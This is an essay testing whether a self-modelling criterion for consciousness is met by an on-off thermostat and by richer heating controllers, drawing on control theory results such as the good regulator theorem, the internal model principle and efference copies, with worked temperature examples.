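# Self-Modelling as a Criterion for Consciousness, and Whether a Thermostat Meets It

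## The question, the device and the criterion

A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature. The simplest kind turns a heater on when the room gets colder than a lower limit and off when the room gets warmer than an upper one. Philosophers of mind often discuss thermostats because they sense something about their surroundings and act on it, and have few other properties to confuse the matter. Anyone who holds that sensing and acting make a thing conscious has to address whether a thermostat is conscious.

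According to the self-model criterion, a system is conscious if it models itself as an actor in an environment larger than itself, which takes more than sensing and acting. A person reaching for a cup plainly does something like this, since she has some grasp of the table, her own arm, and what the arm is about to do to the cup. A thermostat also acts in a room much larger than itself, and what it does next depends on what its heater did before. Does that amount to modelling itself as an actor? If not, what would an engineer have to add?

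### The sense of "conscious"

The word "consciousness" has several uses, and the answer for a thermostat differs between them. The criterion concerns phenomenal consciousness, and the standard phrase for it comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), which held that a creature has conscious mental states exactly when there is "something that it is like to be" that creature. People often misread the phrase as asking for a comparison, but Nagel explained in a footnote that he meant how things are for the subject, not what they resemble. For a thermostat in a room at 19 °C, the question is whether the cold feels like anything to the thermostat, even if that feeling has little in common with a human chill.

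Being awake is different from having experiences, since people have experiences, often vivid ones, while dreaming. The closest a thermostat comes to being awake is having its power on, and nobody thinks this settles whether it has experiences.

Intelligence and consciousness can also occur separately, at least in principle. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) treat the two as logically independent in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a study of theories of consciousness and how they apply to machines. They suspect that the two may still go together in practice, because the features that theories associate with consciousness overlap with those that general intelligence needs. This overlap makes it easy to assume, without argument, that a controller that is better at heating is also closer to being conscious.

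Consciousness does not require a system to describe itself in words. Nagel assumed that animals without language have experiences, and Chandaria and colleagues point to complete locked-in syndrome, in which a patient is conscious but shows no behavioural sign of it. A system's description of itself also does not prove that it is conscious. Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, distinguishes experience from introspective report, by which he means any observable output that purports to disclose the mental state of whatever produced it. He argues that human reports are good evidence because so much behavioural, neural and developmental evidence about humans supports them. If a thermostat had a small screen that read "I feel cold" whenever the heater was on, the words would not show that it felt cold.

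The distinction between phenomenal consciousness and self-consciousness bears most directly on the criterion. Chandaria and colleagues connect self-consciousness with a system's ability to model itself as separate from its surroundings and its awareness of doing so. They leave open whether having this ability feels like anything. According to the self-model criterion, modelling oneself in the right way is enough for experience. This is a bold claim about the world, so defining "conscious" to fit it would not make it true.

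### One room and one thermostat

*Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (Elshatlawy, Rickles and colleagues, 2025) divides a simple control device into a sensor, a processing unit and an actuator. In a thermostat, the sensor measures the temperature, the processing unit compares it with a set-point (the target temperature), and the actuator turns the heater on or off. This arrangement is a feedback controller because the heater changes the temperature that the sensor measures next.

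Some numbers make it easier to see what the device does and does not contain. Suppose that a room obeys the equation

dT/dt = (T_out + 20u − T) / 2

where T is the room temperature and T_out the outside temperature, both in °C, time is in hours, and u is the heater setting, from 0 (off) to 1 (full power). The sum T_out + 20u is the temperature that the room is heading for: that of the outdoors, plus up to 20 degrees from the heater. The room approaches it at an hourly rate of half the remaining gap. With 5 °C outside, the room heads for 25 °C when the heater is full on and for 5 °C when it is off.

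The set-point is 20 °C, and the heater switches on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C. When it switches on, the room warms at 2.75 degrees an hour, slowing to 2.25 as it nears the upper limit. The climb takes 2 ln(5.5/4.5) = 0.401 hours, or about 24 minutes. When the heater switches off, the room is 15.5 degrees warmer than the outdoors and cools much faster than it warmed. It returns to 19.5 °C after 2 ln(15.5/14.5) = 0.133 hours, or about 8 minutes. The whole cycle takes 32 minutes, and the heater is on for 75% of it. This matches the steady setting that would hold the room at exactly 20 °C, since 5 + 20u = 20 gives u = 0.75.

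A heater fixed at 0.75 of full power would therefore do just as well until the weather changed. If the outside temperature rose to 10 °C, the fixed heater would let the room drift up to 25 °C, whereas the thermostat would keep it between its limits by alternating 12 minutes of heating with 12 of cooling. At 0 °C outside, even full power can warm the room only towards 20 °C, which is below the upper limit, so the heater runs without a break. No part of the device measures the outdoor temperature. Yet while the heater is cycling, someone timing it could work out that temperature from the share of time it runs. Anyone applying a criterion based on models has to decide whether the thermostat thereby has a model of the outdoors.

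The controller does store one bit over time, the present state of its switch. It needs this bit because the temperature reading alone does not determine the output. At exactly 20 °C, the heater is on if the room is warming and off if it is cooling. Elshatlawy and colleagues describe an even simpler version with two internal states (ON and OFF) and two inputs (Cold and Hot), in which Cold always leads to ON and Hot always leads to OFF. They count even this as a "minimal observer", although its earlier state makes no difference. They list seven features that recur in many kinds of observers, from sensing to a boundary between self and environment. Their minimal definition leaves out two of the seven, an internal model and self-monitoring, which are roughly what the self-model criterion requires. They add that minimal observers do not entail consciousness.

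Between switchings the stored bit stays the same, for 24 minutes and then for 8. In *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, Romain Brette argues that experience needs change through time, so a thing in a fixed state such as "hot" or "cold" cannot have any. Brette's example comes from the television series *Bewitched*, in which a witch twitches her nose and everyone else freezes. When they unfreeze they have noticed nothing, because for them no time has passed. The argument may prove less than it seems to. In many thermostats the sensor is a metal strip that bends continuously as the room warms, so the device changes even while its two-state description stays the same.

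### Five conditions

The one-sentence criterion packs several demands together. There must be a model; the model must reach a larger environment; the system must be in it, and in it as an actor; and the modelling must be the work of the system, since its designer surely has a model too. Taken apart, the conditions are these:

1. The system contains a model.
2. The model covers an environment beyond the sensor reading.
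3. The system has a place in the model.
4. The system figures there as a cause of changes.
5. The system itself uses the model.

A model, in this sense, is an internal state or process whose structure corresponds to something else and which the system uses as a stand-in for that thing. A copy of the room equation in a controller's memory would be a model if the controller used it to calculate its next command.

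To apply the second condition, we have to know where the system ends. Winfield (2014), in *Robots with Internal Models*, observes that when control engineers put an internal model into a controller, the equations usually describe only the "plant", meaning the thing being controlled, and include the environment only as certain outside disturbances. The robots that interest Winfield simulate both themselves and their surroundings. This contrast is less clear for a heating controller, because its plant is a room, which is also most of its environment. The least confusing division counts the controller and its heater as the system, and the room's air and the weather as the environment. A controller that stored the room equation would then have terms for the environment (T and T_out) and a term for part of itself (20u).

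A system can meet condition 3 without meeting condition 4. A controller might store a floor plan with the heater marked on it, which would give the system a place in the model but no effect there. In the room equation, the heater does have an effect, because a higher u makes T rise. Bennett, in *No Selves, No Consciousness*, requires something close to condition 4. He describes a "first-order self" that tags whether the system caused a change or only observed it, and he takes this tag to underpin subjective experience. In the heated room, the tag would distinguish the heater's warmth from the afternoon sun's.

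The fifth condition deliberately repeats part of the definition of a model because this point is easy to get wrong. Software could run a full simulation of a house, heater included, and show it on a technician's screen while the heater went on switching at 19.5 and 20.5 °C as before. Only the technician would be using the model, not the heating system. Brette has a more radical version of the worry. He suggests that nothing in the thermostat would function differently if a random number generator replaced the temperature sensor, and that only an outside observer can link the thermostat's states with temperature. He is right about the wiring, since the room would no longer stay near 20 °C but no part of an on-off thermostat would register the failure.

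Designs that aim at conditions 3 to 5 exist on paper. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021) describes a formal machine, the Conscious Turing Machine, in which one processor builds models of the world and tags their parts as self, not-self or unknown. The processor also helps plan actions and predict what self and not-self will do. In the 1940s, the psychologist Kenneth Craik had already remarked that an organism could behave intelligently if it carried in its head a "small-scale model of external reality and of its own possible actions". Holland (2007), in *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness*, proposed to build this into a robot by letting a model of the agent interact with a model of the world. He claimed only that the inner model of the agent might be a useful analogue of a conscious entity. The self-model criterion is much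 easier to refute because it claims actual consciousness rather than an analogue.

### Sufficient, necessary, or a matter of degree

How one would refute it depends on what its supporters claim for it.

They may claim that the five conditions are sufficient, so that anything which meets them all is conscious. A single device that meets them all and has no experience would refute this claim. Heating controllers are good candidates because an engineer can add the conditions cheaply, one at a time. But such a counterexample is only as strong as our confidence that the device has no experience. Chandaria and colleagues built a probability model of consciousness in which a human scores 1.00 and a thermostat 0.00, but they use these two cases to check that the model gives sensible results. The thermostat's score therefore reflects what nearly everyone already believes and is not further evidence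 for it. Brette shares this belief but declines to use it as a premise. He reasons that consciousness is subjective, so any judgement about what has it will depend on theory, and a theory is not wrong merely because it ascribes consciousness to surprising things.

If the conditions are read as necessary, nothing is conscious unless it meets them. A thermostat that fails the conditions and feels nothing fits this claim, so it can't serve as a counterexample. A creature with experiences but no self-model would refute the claim. *Systems Explaining Systems* (2026) presents a framework that derives intelligence and consciousness from the same process. In this framework, modelling the external environment is not sufficient for consciousness, which begins when a system also interprets its own activity within that environment. Bennett makes the narrower claim that his hierarchy of selves is necessary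 for human-like consciousness, which leaves room for other kinds of experience. *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023), by contrast, points out that not all theories of consciousness require agency. The philosopher David Chalmers goes further in *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*. He lists language, introspection and perhaps even a concept of self as frills that simple animals may lack, and asks why experience should require any of them.

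The criterion may also be a matter of degree, so that the more a system models itself as an actor, the more conscious it is. This needs a scale, and the five conditions do not provide one. Suppose one controller has a rich model of the weather that does not include itself, while another models only the wear on its own heater. Each meets three of the conditions (1, 2 and 5 for the first, 1, 3 and 5 for the second), but the criterion does not imply that they are equally conscious. Brette objects to all scales of this kind because dreaming, being awake and being self-conscious differ in kind, not in amount. At the bottom of the scale, a supporter who gives partial credit for one stored bit has to accept that light switches are faintly conscious, while one who gives no credit has brought back a threshold, which degrees were supposed to make unnecessary.

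### Six controllers and three answers

An on-off thermostat is a poor test of the sufficient reading if it turns out to fail several conditions at once. There is a reason to try better controllers too. Holland and Goodman, in *(Autonomous robots) +(Dynamic environment) +(Intelligent control) =Consciousness?*, start from the observation that the animals people suspect of being conscious tend to be those they think highly intelligent. By analogy with engineering, they continue, the most intelligent animals must have adaptive controllers that predict by means of a model, so something in the structure of such controllers may enable a system to be conscious. This is a hunch that rests on an analogy, but one can look into it with a heater and a room. Six controllers, all of which could heat the room described above, cover the range:

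- The on-off thermostat switches the heater at two temperature limits and stores nothing else.
- The integral controller sets the heater power partly from the accumulated past error.
- The estimating controller predicts the room temperature from a stored model and a copy of its own heater command.
- The self-testing controller also switches its heater in order to find out whether a change came from itself or from outside.
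- The self-calibrating controller also learns from data how strongly its own heater acts.
- The planning controller compares the predicted results of several possible heater schedules before it acts.

Writers divide roughly three ways on the first of these. Some answer with a minimal yes. Chalmers thinks it just possible, because he finds no principled place to stop attributing consciousness on the way down from dogs to very simple systems. Elshatlawy and colleagues remark that a thermostat could also have an extremely rudimentary form of consciousness under integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by how far a system integrates information. That depends on the version of the theory. Benoît Girard, a reader of Brette's post, replied that such a thermostat would have no consciousness under the 2014 version, since signals inside it run in only one direction.

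Others answer no, because a condition is missing. The psychologist Axel Cleeremans denies that a thermostat is conscious because it has no knowledge of its own states, and Brette reaches the same verdict by asking what the world would be like from inside the box. In an ordinary thermostat the signal "cold" and the action "heat" always occur together, so from inside there is only a binary signal that occasionally flips. If the device could choose when to heat, and could remember, there would be regularities to discover. In the room above, heating from 19.5 °C for an hour instead of the usual 24 minutes would bring the room to about 21.7 °C, and it would then take nearly 17 minutes instead of 8 to cool back to 19.5 °C. A controller that could detect such a pattern would have the beginnings of a concept of temperature and of how its own heater affects it.

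The third answer is no, because the criterion is wrong. Nagel argued that every analysis of the mind in terms of functional states is logically compatible with the absence of experience, since one could ascribe the same states to robots that felt nothing. By that argument, a planning controller could meet all five conditions without this settling whether it is conscious. Khadangi proposes a different criterion, which requires a physically continuing process that inherits the consequences of the distinctions it makes and cannot pass them on to anything else. He conjectures that such inheritance is necessary and sufficient for the most basic kind of experience, and he does not require a self-model.

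## Testing whether a controller contains a model at all

According to one argument, any working controller would almost automatically meet the first of the five conditions, that the system contains a model. To hold a temperature steady, a device has to match its actions to whatever disturbs the temperature, and it seems that to do this it must contain a model of those disturbances. Every thermostat would then be partway to a self-model, and an animal that regulates its own body would be further along.

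In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) offered a mathematical proof that a good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. They concluded that brains must model their environment to regulate successfully and efficiently for survival. The paper has more than 1,700 citations, but according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, people still dispute whether it shows what its title claims.

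### The good regulator theorem and its repair

In Conant and Ashby's setting, a regulator and the system it regulates jointly produce an outcome. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, the regulator is whatever in the hunter's brain controls the shot, the system includes the bird and the gun, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. A regulator is optimal if the outcomes vary as little as possible. Conant and Ashby measure this variation by the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each outcome. The entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs. According to their theorem, the simplest optimal regulator responds to each event in the system in one fixed way, so the regulator's events are a function of the system's.

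To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event in different ways, which lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would make the outcomes less varied, so the regulator was not optimal. Its responses to the same event must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and a simpler regulator could use just one of them.

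In the theorem, "model" means only this function. When it is 0, 5 or 10 °C outside, the heater settings that hold the room at 20 °C are 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5 respectively. A device that always produced these settings would count as a model of the weather, even if it only looked them up on a printed card. The on-off thermostat may not meet even this standard, because its response depends on the room's recent history as well as its present temperature.

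Conant and Ashby considered a thermostat's kind of regulation primitive because it reacts only after the temperature has drifted from its setting, so some variation always remains. A cow's brain has a similar reflex, but sensors in its skin normally detect cold air before its blood cools. The equivalent for a heating system would be an outdoor thermometer.

*Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the main result correct but trivial. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects more specifically that a regulator which merely copied its input to its output would count as a model, and that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state. In his repaired version, the regulator receives information in two rounds and has to store something between them. He makes four assumptions:

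- The regulator's decisions are optimal.
- It needs information from the earlier round when it finally acts.
- Storage is costly, so it keeps as little as it can.
- The later information can set many different tasks, enough that any difference in what the first round revealed about the system would matter for at least one of them.

Under these assumptions, the regulator must store the equivalent of a probability distribution over the system's possible states, given the first round of data. This is a model in the ordinary sense, though the theorem does not determine how the regulator encodes it.

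A heating controller would fit this description if it monitored the room all evening and then, at midnight, received one of many possible instructions. It might be told to reach 22 °C by six o'clock, or to use as little power as possible without letting the pipes freeze. It would have to keep all the information about the weather and the room in the evening's readings, because any of it might matter. An ordinary thermostat always has the same task, for which one bit of information is enough. The repaired theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a model in a thermostat. Where the theorem does apply, the model is of the regulated system, which need not include the regulator.

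### The internal model principle

The internal model principle, a different result from control engineering, links regulation more tightly to what is inside the controller. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, showed that a controller needs feedback of the quantity it regulates if it is to keep regulating perfectly when the system's properties change slightly. It also needs, inside the feedback loop, a model of the dynamics that generate the disturbances.

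The heated room shows why feedback is not enough. Suppose that the heater setting is proportional to the error, at 0.5 per °C:

u = 0.5 (20 − T)

When it is 5 °C outside, the room settles where T = 5 + 10 (20 − T), which gives 18.6 °C. It cannot settle at 20 °C, because the heater would be off at zero error. A stronger response reduces the error. At 5 per °C, the room settles within 0.15 degrees of the set-point, but the heater then swings from off to full power over a fifth of a degree. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) describes this as the general situation, in which error feedback alone can shrink the final error only by responding very strongly.

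An engineer could instead add a constant 0.75 to the proportional rule. The room would then settle at exactly 20 °C, but only while it was 5 °C outside. At 10 °C outside, it would settle at about 20.5 °C. The principle concerns regulation that still works when conditions change, because a controller with the right constant can regulate perfectly under one set of conditions by luck.

The integral controller adds a stored value q that grows while the room is too cold and shrinks while it is too warm:

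u = 0.5 (20 − T) + q, dq/dt = 0.5 (20 − T)

The stored value, q, stops changing only when the error is zero, so the room has to settle at 20 °C, and by then q alone determines the heat supplied. q settles at 0.75 when it is 5 °C outside and at 0.5 when it is 10 °C, although the controller receives no reading of the outdoor temperature.

The "model" in this controller is its rule for q. Steady weather obeys the equation dT_out/dt = 0, and once the error has gone, the stored value obeys dq/dt = 0, so the controller contains a very simple copy of what generates steady weather. When the weather changes, the copy is wrong and an error returns. If the outside temperature falls by one degree an hour, the room stays at 19.9 °C until the heater reaches full power. A daily rise and fall of 4 degrees around 5 °C outside leaves a daily error of about 0.1 degrees either way. To remove that error too,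 the controller would need an internal oscillation with a 24-hour period, which we could more naturally call a model of something outdoors.

### Does the stored value model the weather?

The stored value certainly varies with the weather. But let b be the number of degrees by which the heater at full power can warm the room, which has been 20 so far. The value at which q settles is then

q = (20 − T_out) / b

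The value of q is 1.0 both when it is 0 °C outside and the heater is at full strength (20/20) and when it is 5 °C outside and the heater has lost a quarter of its strength (15/15). The stored value therefore doesn't distinguish colder weather from a fault in the device. Guests whose body heat warms the room by five degrees would have the same effect on q as a rise from 5 to 10 °C outside.

The internal model principle explains the confusion. The controller copies the generator of a disturbance, and steady weather and a steadily weak heater have the same generator because both stay constant. Wonham's proof that the controller contains a faithful copy of the outside world assumes "detectability", which roughly means that different states of that world make a difference to the controller. When both the weather and the heater's strength can vary, one stored number cannot satisfy this assumption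 because it reflects only their combination.

One assumption behind Wonham's version is that the controller runs without responding to outside input while the system is on target. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) consider this a strong assumption that many control strategies violate. An on-off thermostat violates it, because its switch has to respond whenever the temperature reaches a limit. This version of the principle therefore does not show that a thermostat contains a model.

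For controllers that do satisfy the assumptions, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues derive a model of the full system, including the environment, the plant and the controller itself. Their "model" is a mapping between two systems, and it exists in a designer's or theorist's descriptions of them. The researchers explicitly contrast it with an internal model in the sense of an actual mechanism in the controller. So although their model covers the controller, it cannot meet the fifth condition, that the system itself uses the model.

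### The Watt governor as a predictor

The Watt governor regulates a steam engine's speed with two balls on hinged arms that spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. Philosophers of cognitive science have used the governor as a standard example of a system that controls something well without any internal representation.

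Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, nevertheless derived an equation for it from active inference, a theory on which organisms perceive and act so as to reduce the errors in their predictions. They began by writing down a generative model, meaning a model that predicts sensory input from its assumed causes:

ψ = x + z

x′ = −α (x − ψ₀) + w

Here ψ is the angle of the arms, which plays the part of the sensory input. The hidden state x is its assumed cause, z and w are uncertainties, and α sets how quickly x is supposed to return to ψ₀, the angle at which the engine runs at the right speed. If μ is the governor's supposed best estimate of x, the quantity to minimise is

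F = ½ [π_z (ψ − μ)² + π_w (μ′ + α (μ − ψ₀))²] + constant

The first term is the squared difference between the sensed angle and the estimate, and the second is the squared difference between the change in the estimate and the change the model predicts. The weights π_z and π_w represent the assumed precision of each source of information. Perception reduces F by adjusting μ, and action reduces it by changing ψ.

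Two assumptions then simplify the result. If α is very large, the estimate is almost immediately equal to ψ₀ and stays there, so only the rule for action remains:

da/dt = −K (ψ − ψ₀)

The other assumption fixes the constants. The three researchers set the precision π_z to a ratio of the engine's physical constants and chose the assumed effect of action on the angle so that the rule matches the standard equation for how the engine's speed changes near equilibrium.

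Because the match depends on choosing the constants, it shows only that the governor can be described this way, not that it makes predictions. The first assumption also removed the estimate as a separate variable. The same steps work for the heated room. Replacing the arm angle with the temperature and ψ₀ with 20 °C gives du/dt = K (20 − T), which is integral action. The controller's "predicted" temperature would then stay at 20 °C even in a freezing room with a broken heater. Since no evidence could change this value, it would ordinarily be called a target.

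Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg conclude that looking for the generative model inside the governor would be a category mistake, because the model's uncertainties and its value of α are part of the observer's analysis. They still think the mathematics is useful for describing systems. But if almost any system can be described as reducing prediction error, that description explains little about minds in particular, which is a difficulty for theories of consciousness based on prediction.

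### Is a useful ascription enough?

The generative model of the governor is an as-if model, which means an observer can ascribe it to the governor to describe its behaviour, whether or not the governor contains it. Scientists often use such models. In the podcast interview *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (AXRP, 2022), Wentworth says that biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as keeping an internal model of the world and making decisions, while the models they write down are simple dynamics. If describing a system as having a model helps people to understand and predict it, why require that the system contain one?

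Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, give this attitude its most precise form. They count a device as regulating successfully if there are starting conditions from which it and its environment never leave a set of acceptable states. An observer can then interpret each of the device's internal states as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany it. They prove that these beliefs always change consistently as the device acts and receives input. Every successful regulator therefore has a model in the sense that an observer can interpret it as having one.

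The proof also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the ascribed belief never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial. The on-off thermostat's model is also trivial while the thermostat is cycling. Whether the heater is on or off, the room may be anywhere between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, and neither switch position narrows down the weather, so the ascribed belief is the same in both. The integral controller's ascribed belief does change with the circumstances. When the controller has settled with q at 0.75, the belief is that T_out + 0.75b = 20, and when it has settled with q at 0.5, the belief is that T_out + 0.5b = 20. Each belief is still about the combined effect of the weather and the heater, not about either one separately.

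Virgo and colleagues also undermine the idea that an animal must have a model of itself to regulate its own body. Their theorem covers that case, but it yields a model of the environment.

They accept that the observer chooses where the device ends, what its goal is and how it achieves that goal. They add that the choice is not arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. This view is reasonable for models in general but a poor basis for a claim about consciousness, because whether something has experiences should not depend on how somebody else interprets it. If an observer's interpretation were enough, a doorstop would meet the first condition, and different observers could attribute different models to the same device without any of them being wrong.

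Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, take a similar objection much further. They argue that even whether a physical mechanism performs a computation depends on choices about its states, its boundaries and what they mean, so no such description could be what makes a system conscious. If they are right, requiring an internal part does not help, since somebody has to pick out the part. An engineer does choose which stored value to test and how to interpret it, but she does not choose what happens when she changes it.

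Those who require a model to be an internal part want something that can be altered separately from the rest of the system and that can be wrong. The part need not be physically separate, since a brain might spread one model across millions of connections that also do other work. It is enough that some intervention, however many connections it involves, changes what the system takes to be the case without changing its goals or senses. This looser standard suits the self-model criterion better, because the fifth condition already requires the system to use its own model.

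### A usable test

A model should also go on working when its object is out of sight. Wonham quotes Mark Twain's account of learning to pilot a Mississippi steamboat, in which his teacher tells him to steer by the shape of the river in his head, whatever he sees in front of him. A test can combine this requirement with the others:

1. Pick an internal state and say what it stands for.
2. Change that state directly, leaving the sensor and the target alone. The device should act as though the thing it stands for had changed.
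3. Disconnect the sensor. The state should go on guiding the device.
4. Change the thing itself while the sensor is disconnected. The device should now go wrong in the way that an outdated state would predict.
5. Look for other interpretations that fit these results equally well. The state stands for nothing more specific than what they have in common.

The on-off thermostat has few parts that could count as a model. Its metal strip can give a wrong reading, for instance if a lamp warms it, but it holds no information once it is cut off from the room's heat. Its two temperature limits persist, but they set what the temperature should be, so they cannot misrepresent the actual temperature. An observer could infer the weather from how long the heater runs, but no part of the thermostat registers the running time. There is therefore nothing to alter at step 2, and the model of the outdoors is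 only an as-if model.

The remaining candidate for a model is the stored bit. If the sensor sticks at 20 °C while the heater is on, the bit also stays on and the room overheats. One could interpret the bit as a record, now out of date, that the room last touched its lower limit. One could equally interpret it as a command to keep heating, which does not describe anything. Even if the bit is a record, it records only a past reading of the thermostat's own sensor. The thermostat then fails the second condition, that the model covers an environment beyond the sensor reading, instead of the first.

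The integral controller does better. Suppose it has settled at 20 °C with 5 °C outside, and an engineer changes its stored value from 0.75 to 0.5. The heater immediately drops to the setting that would suit a 10 °C day, and the room cools to about 19.6 °C before the stored value recovers. If she instead fixes the error signal at zero, the stored value stays at 0.75 and holds the room at 20 °C as long as it stays 5 °C outside. If the weather then warms to 10 °C, the room overheats as it would with a heater fixed at 0.75, because the stored value is out of date.

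At step 5, however, the stored value has more than one possible interpretation, because a setting of 0.5 would also suit a 5 °C day and a heater 50% more powerful than the real one. In both cases the room needs the same share of the heater's power, and the stored value represents only that share. The integral controller therefore meets the first condition, though its model covers a single quantity. Whether it meets the second is less clear, because the value represents more than the sensor reading but depends on the heater as well as the environment. Any change in the value that could indicate a weaker heater could equally indicate colder weather.

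## Testing whether the model includes the controller as a cause

The integral controller cannot tell a weak heater from cold weather. To do so, a controller needs information about what it has just done and how the room's temperature then changed. Animals have a similar problem whenever they move.

### The command copy

A sense organ signals the presence and size of a stimulus but not its source. *Organization of an Ascending Circuit that Conveys Flight Motor State* gives the example of a touch-sensitive hair, which bends in the same way whether a predator brushes against the animal or the animal brushes against something stationary. The animal's motor system can supply the missing information because it issues the command to move. The nervous system uses a copy of this command, or command copy, to predict how the movement will affect the senses. Biologists call it an efference copy or a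 corollary discharge, and *A primer on corollary discharges* describes the difference between the two terms as subtle.

The German researchers Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed the idea in 1950, and *A History of Corollary Discharge* describes their experiment on flies. A fly that sees its surroundings drift to the left turns left to keep its view steady. When the fly itself turns right, its view also drifts left, yet the fly does not turn back. It might switch the reflex off while it moves, or it might subtract the drift that its own turn should cause and respond only to what remains. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, which reversed the horizontal movement of its view. Once this fly began to turn in either direction, it kept circling. A fly that had switched off the reflex would have turned normally. But if the fly was subtracting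 a prediction, the prediction now had the wrong sign, so subtracting it enlarged the apparent drift instead of removing it, and the fly kept turning to follow the drift.

A command copy can also help an animal perceive what is outside it. *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* traces the idea to Johann Georg Steinbuch (1770–1818), who noticed that people cannot recognise a spoon by touch when it rolls about in a hand held still. They can recognise it if they move their fingers over it, because they can then relate each sensation to a movement.

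Von Holst and Mittelstaedt gave the name "reafference" to sensory input that an animal's own actions produce. Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, point out that reafference is everywhere, because almost anything an animal does affects its senses. An on-off thermostat has it too, since its heater warms its own sensor, but the thermostat has no process that uses the heater command to predict the warming.

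### Four controllers that predict their own effects

The estimating controller has such a process. In six minutes, the room closes 4.88% of the gap between its present temperature and the temperature it is heading for, so the controller stores the rule

predicted change = 0.0488 (T_out + bu − T)

where b is again the heater's strength in degrees. The sensor supplies T and the command copy supplies u. The designer has fixed b at 20. The outside temperature T_out is an estimate, which the controller revises whenever the measured change differs from the predicted one. It then sets the heater power to (20 − T_out)/b.

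Suppose it is 5 °C outside, the controller's estimate of T_out is correct, and an engineer changes the stored b from 20 to 25. The controller immediately cuts the power from 0.75 to 0.6, which would be right for a stronger heater, and the room starts to cool. The controller then attributes the unpredicted cooling to the weather and lowers its estimate of T_out. It eventually brings the room back to 20 °C with an outside estimate of 1.25 °C, since (20 − 1.25)/25 = 0.75. The error in the stored heater strength has therefore caused an error in the estimated outside temperature. This could not happen in the integral controller, which stores only one number for both.

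On a literal reading, the estimating controller already meets all five conditions. It contains a model with a separate term for the outdoors. Another term, bu, stands for part of the system and makes the predicted temperature rise when u does. The controller also uses the model to set its power. But it cannot correct its value for b, which matters when something goes wrong.

Suppose that the room is at 20 °C, the estimate of T_out is 5 °C, and the heater command is fully on. The controller predicts a rise of 0.24 °C in six minutes but measures a fall of 0.73 °C. A failed heater would explain the fall, and so would a working heater with an outside temperature of −15 °C. The estimating controller always attributes the fall to the weather, because b is fixed in its model. More observation while u = 1 would not help any controller distinguish the two cases, because the room's behaviour then depends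 only on the sum T_out + b. That sum is 5 for a failed heater when it is 5 °C outside, a working heater at −15 °C, and a heater at half strength at −5 °C.

The self-testing controller switches the heater off and measures again. Starting from 20 °C each time, the six-minute changes are:

| | Heater commanded on | Heater commanded off |
|---|---|---|
| Heater dead, 5 °C outside | −0.73 °C | −0.73 °C |
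| Heater at half strength, −5 °C outside | −0.73 °C | −1.22 °C |
| Heater working, −15 °C outside | −0.73 °C | −1.71 °C |

In practice the room would already have cooled to 19.27 °C when the second measurement began, and none of these heaters could bring it back to 20 °C. The temperature would then fall by 0.70 °C with a dead heater and 1.67 °C with a working one, which are just as easy to tell apart. An ordinary control rule would never produce this measurement, because it keeps a heater on while the room is too cold. The self-testing controller has to let the room get colder for a few minutes to test what it can do.

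The test assumes that nothing else changes at the same moment. If the heater is dead but the sun goes behind a cloud just as the controller sends the off command, the faster cooling will look like the loss of the heater's warmth. Switching several times at random moments guards against this, because cloud cover is unrelated to the timing of the switches. The self-testing controller meets the same five conditions as the estimating controller, but it meets the fourth in a more demanding way, because it treats itself as one of several possible causes of what it measures.

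It still produces only a verdict about a particular change, whereas the self-calibrating controller stores a value for b, the heater's strength, and keeps revising it. If both measurements start from the same temperature, b is the difference between the two temperature changes divided by 0.0488. An error of 0.1 °C in either change shifts the result by about two degrees, so the controller has to average over many tests. Its ordinary records of power and room temperature cannot replace these tests. A well-regulated room stays at 20 °C whether the power is 0.75 on a 5 °C day or 0.5 on a 10 °C day, so those records alone would suggest that the heater has no effect. Because the controller keeps revising b, its model of itself can be wrong and then improve, which adds to the fifth condition, that the system itself uses the model.

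The planning controller's model includes several possible futures that differ only in what the controller does, including actions it may never take. Suppose that the room is at 16 °C overnight and must reach 20 °C by six in the morning, with 5 °C outside. A heater of strength b = 20 needs 2 ln(9/5) = 1.18 hours (71 minutes) at full power, so the controller can wait until 4:49. If the heater has weakened to b = 16, the same rise takes 2 ln 5 = 3.22 hours, and heating must begin at 2:47. A planner still using b = 20 would start at 4:49, and the room would reach only 18.2 °C by six.

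### Is "my heater's strength" a self-model?

One could accept all of this and still deny that b has anything to do with a self. Like the rate at which the room loses heat, b measures how strongly one quantity affects another. An engineer could also count the heater as part of the room instead of part of the system. Then b would describe the environment, and the controller would appear in the model only as the command u.

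Suppose a room has two controllers, each with its own heater, and somebody secretly swaps the wires. The room still loses heat at the same rate, and each heater is as strong as before, but the value of b in each controller will gradually change because it depends on whichever heater that controller's commands now operate. So b stands for what the system can do by issuing commands, rather than for a particular heater. In the same way, "my left hand" picks out a different hand for each speaker. This also weakens the objection about the boundary, because b follows the controller's own commands wherever an engineer draws it.

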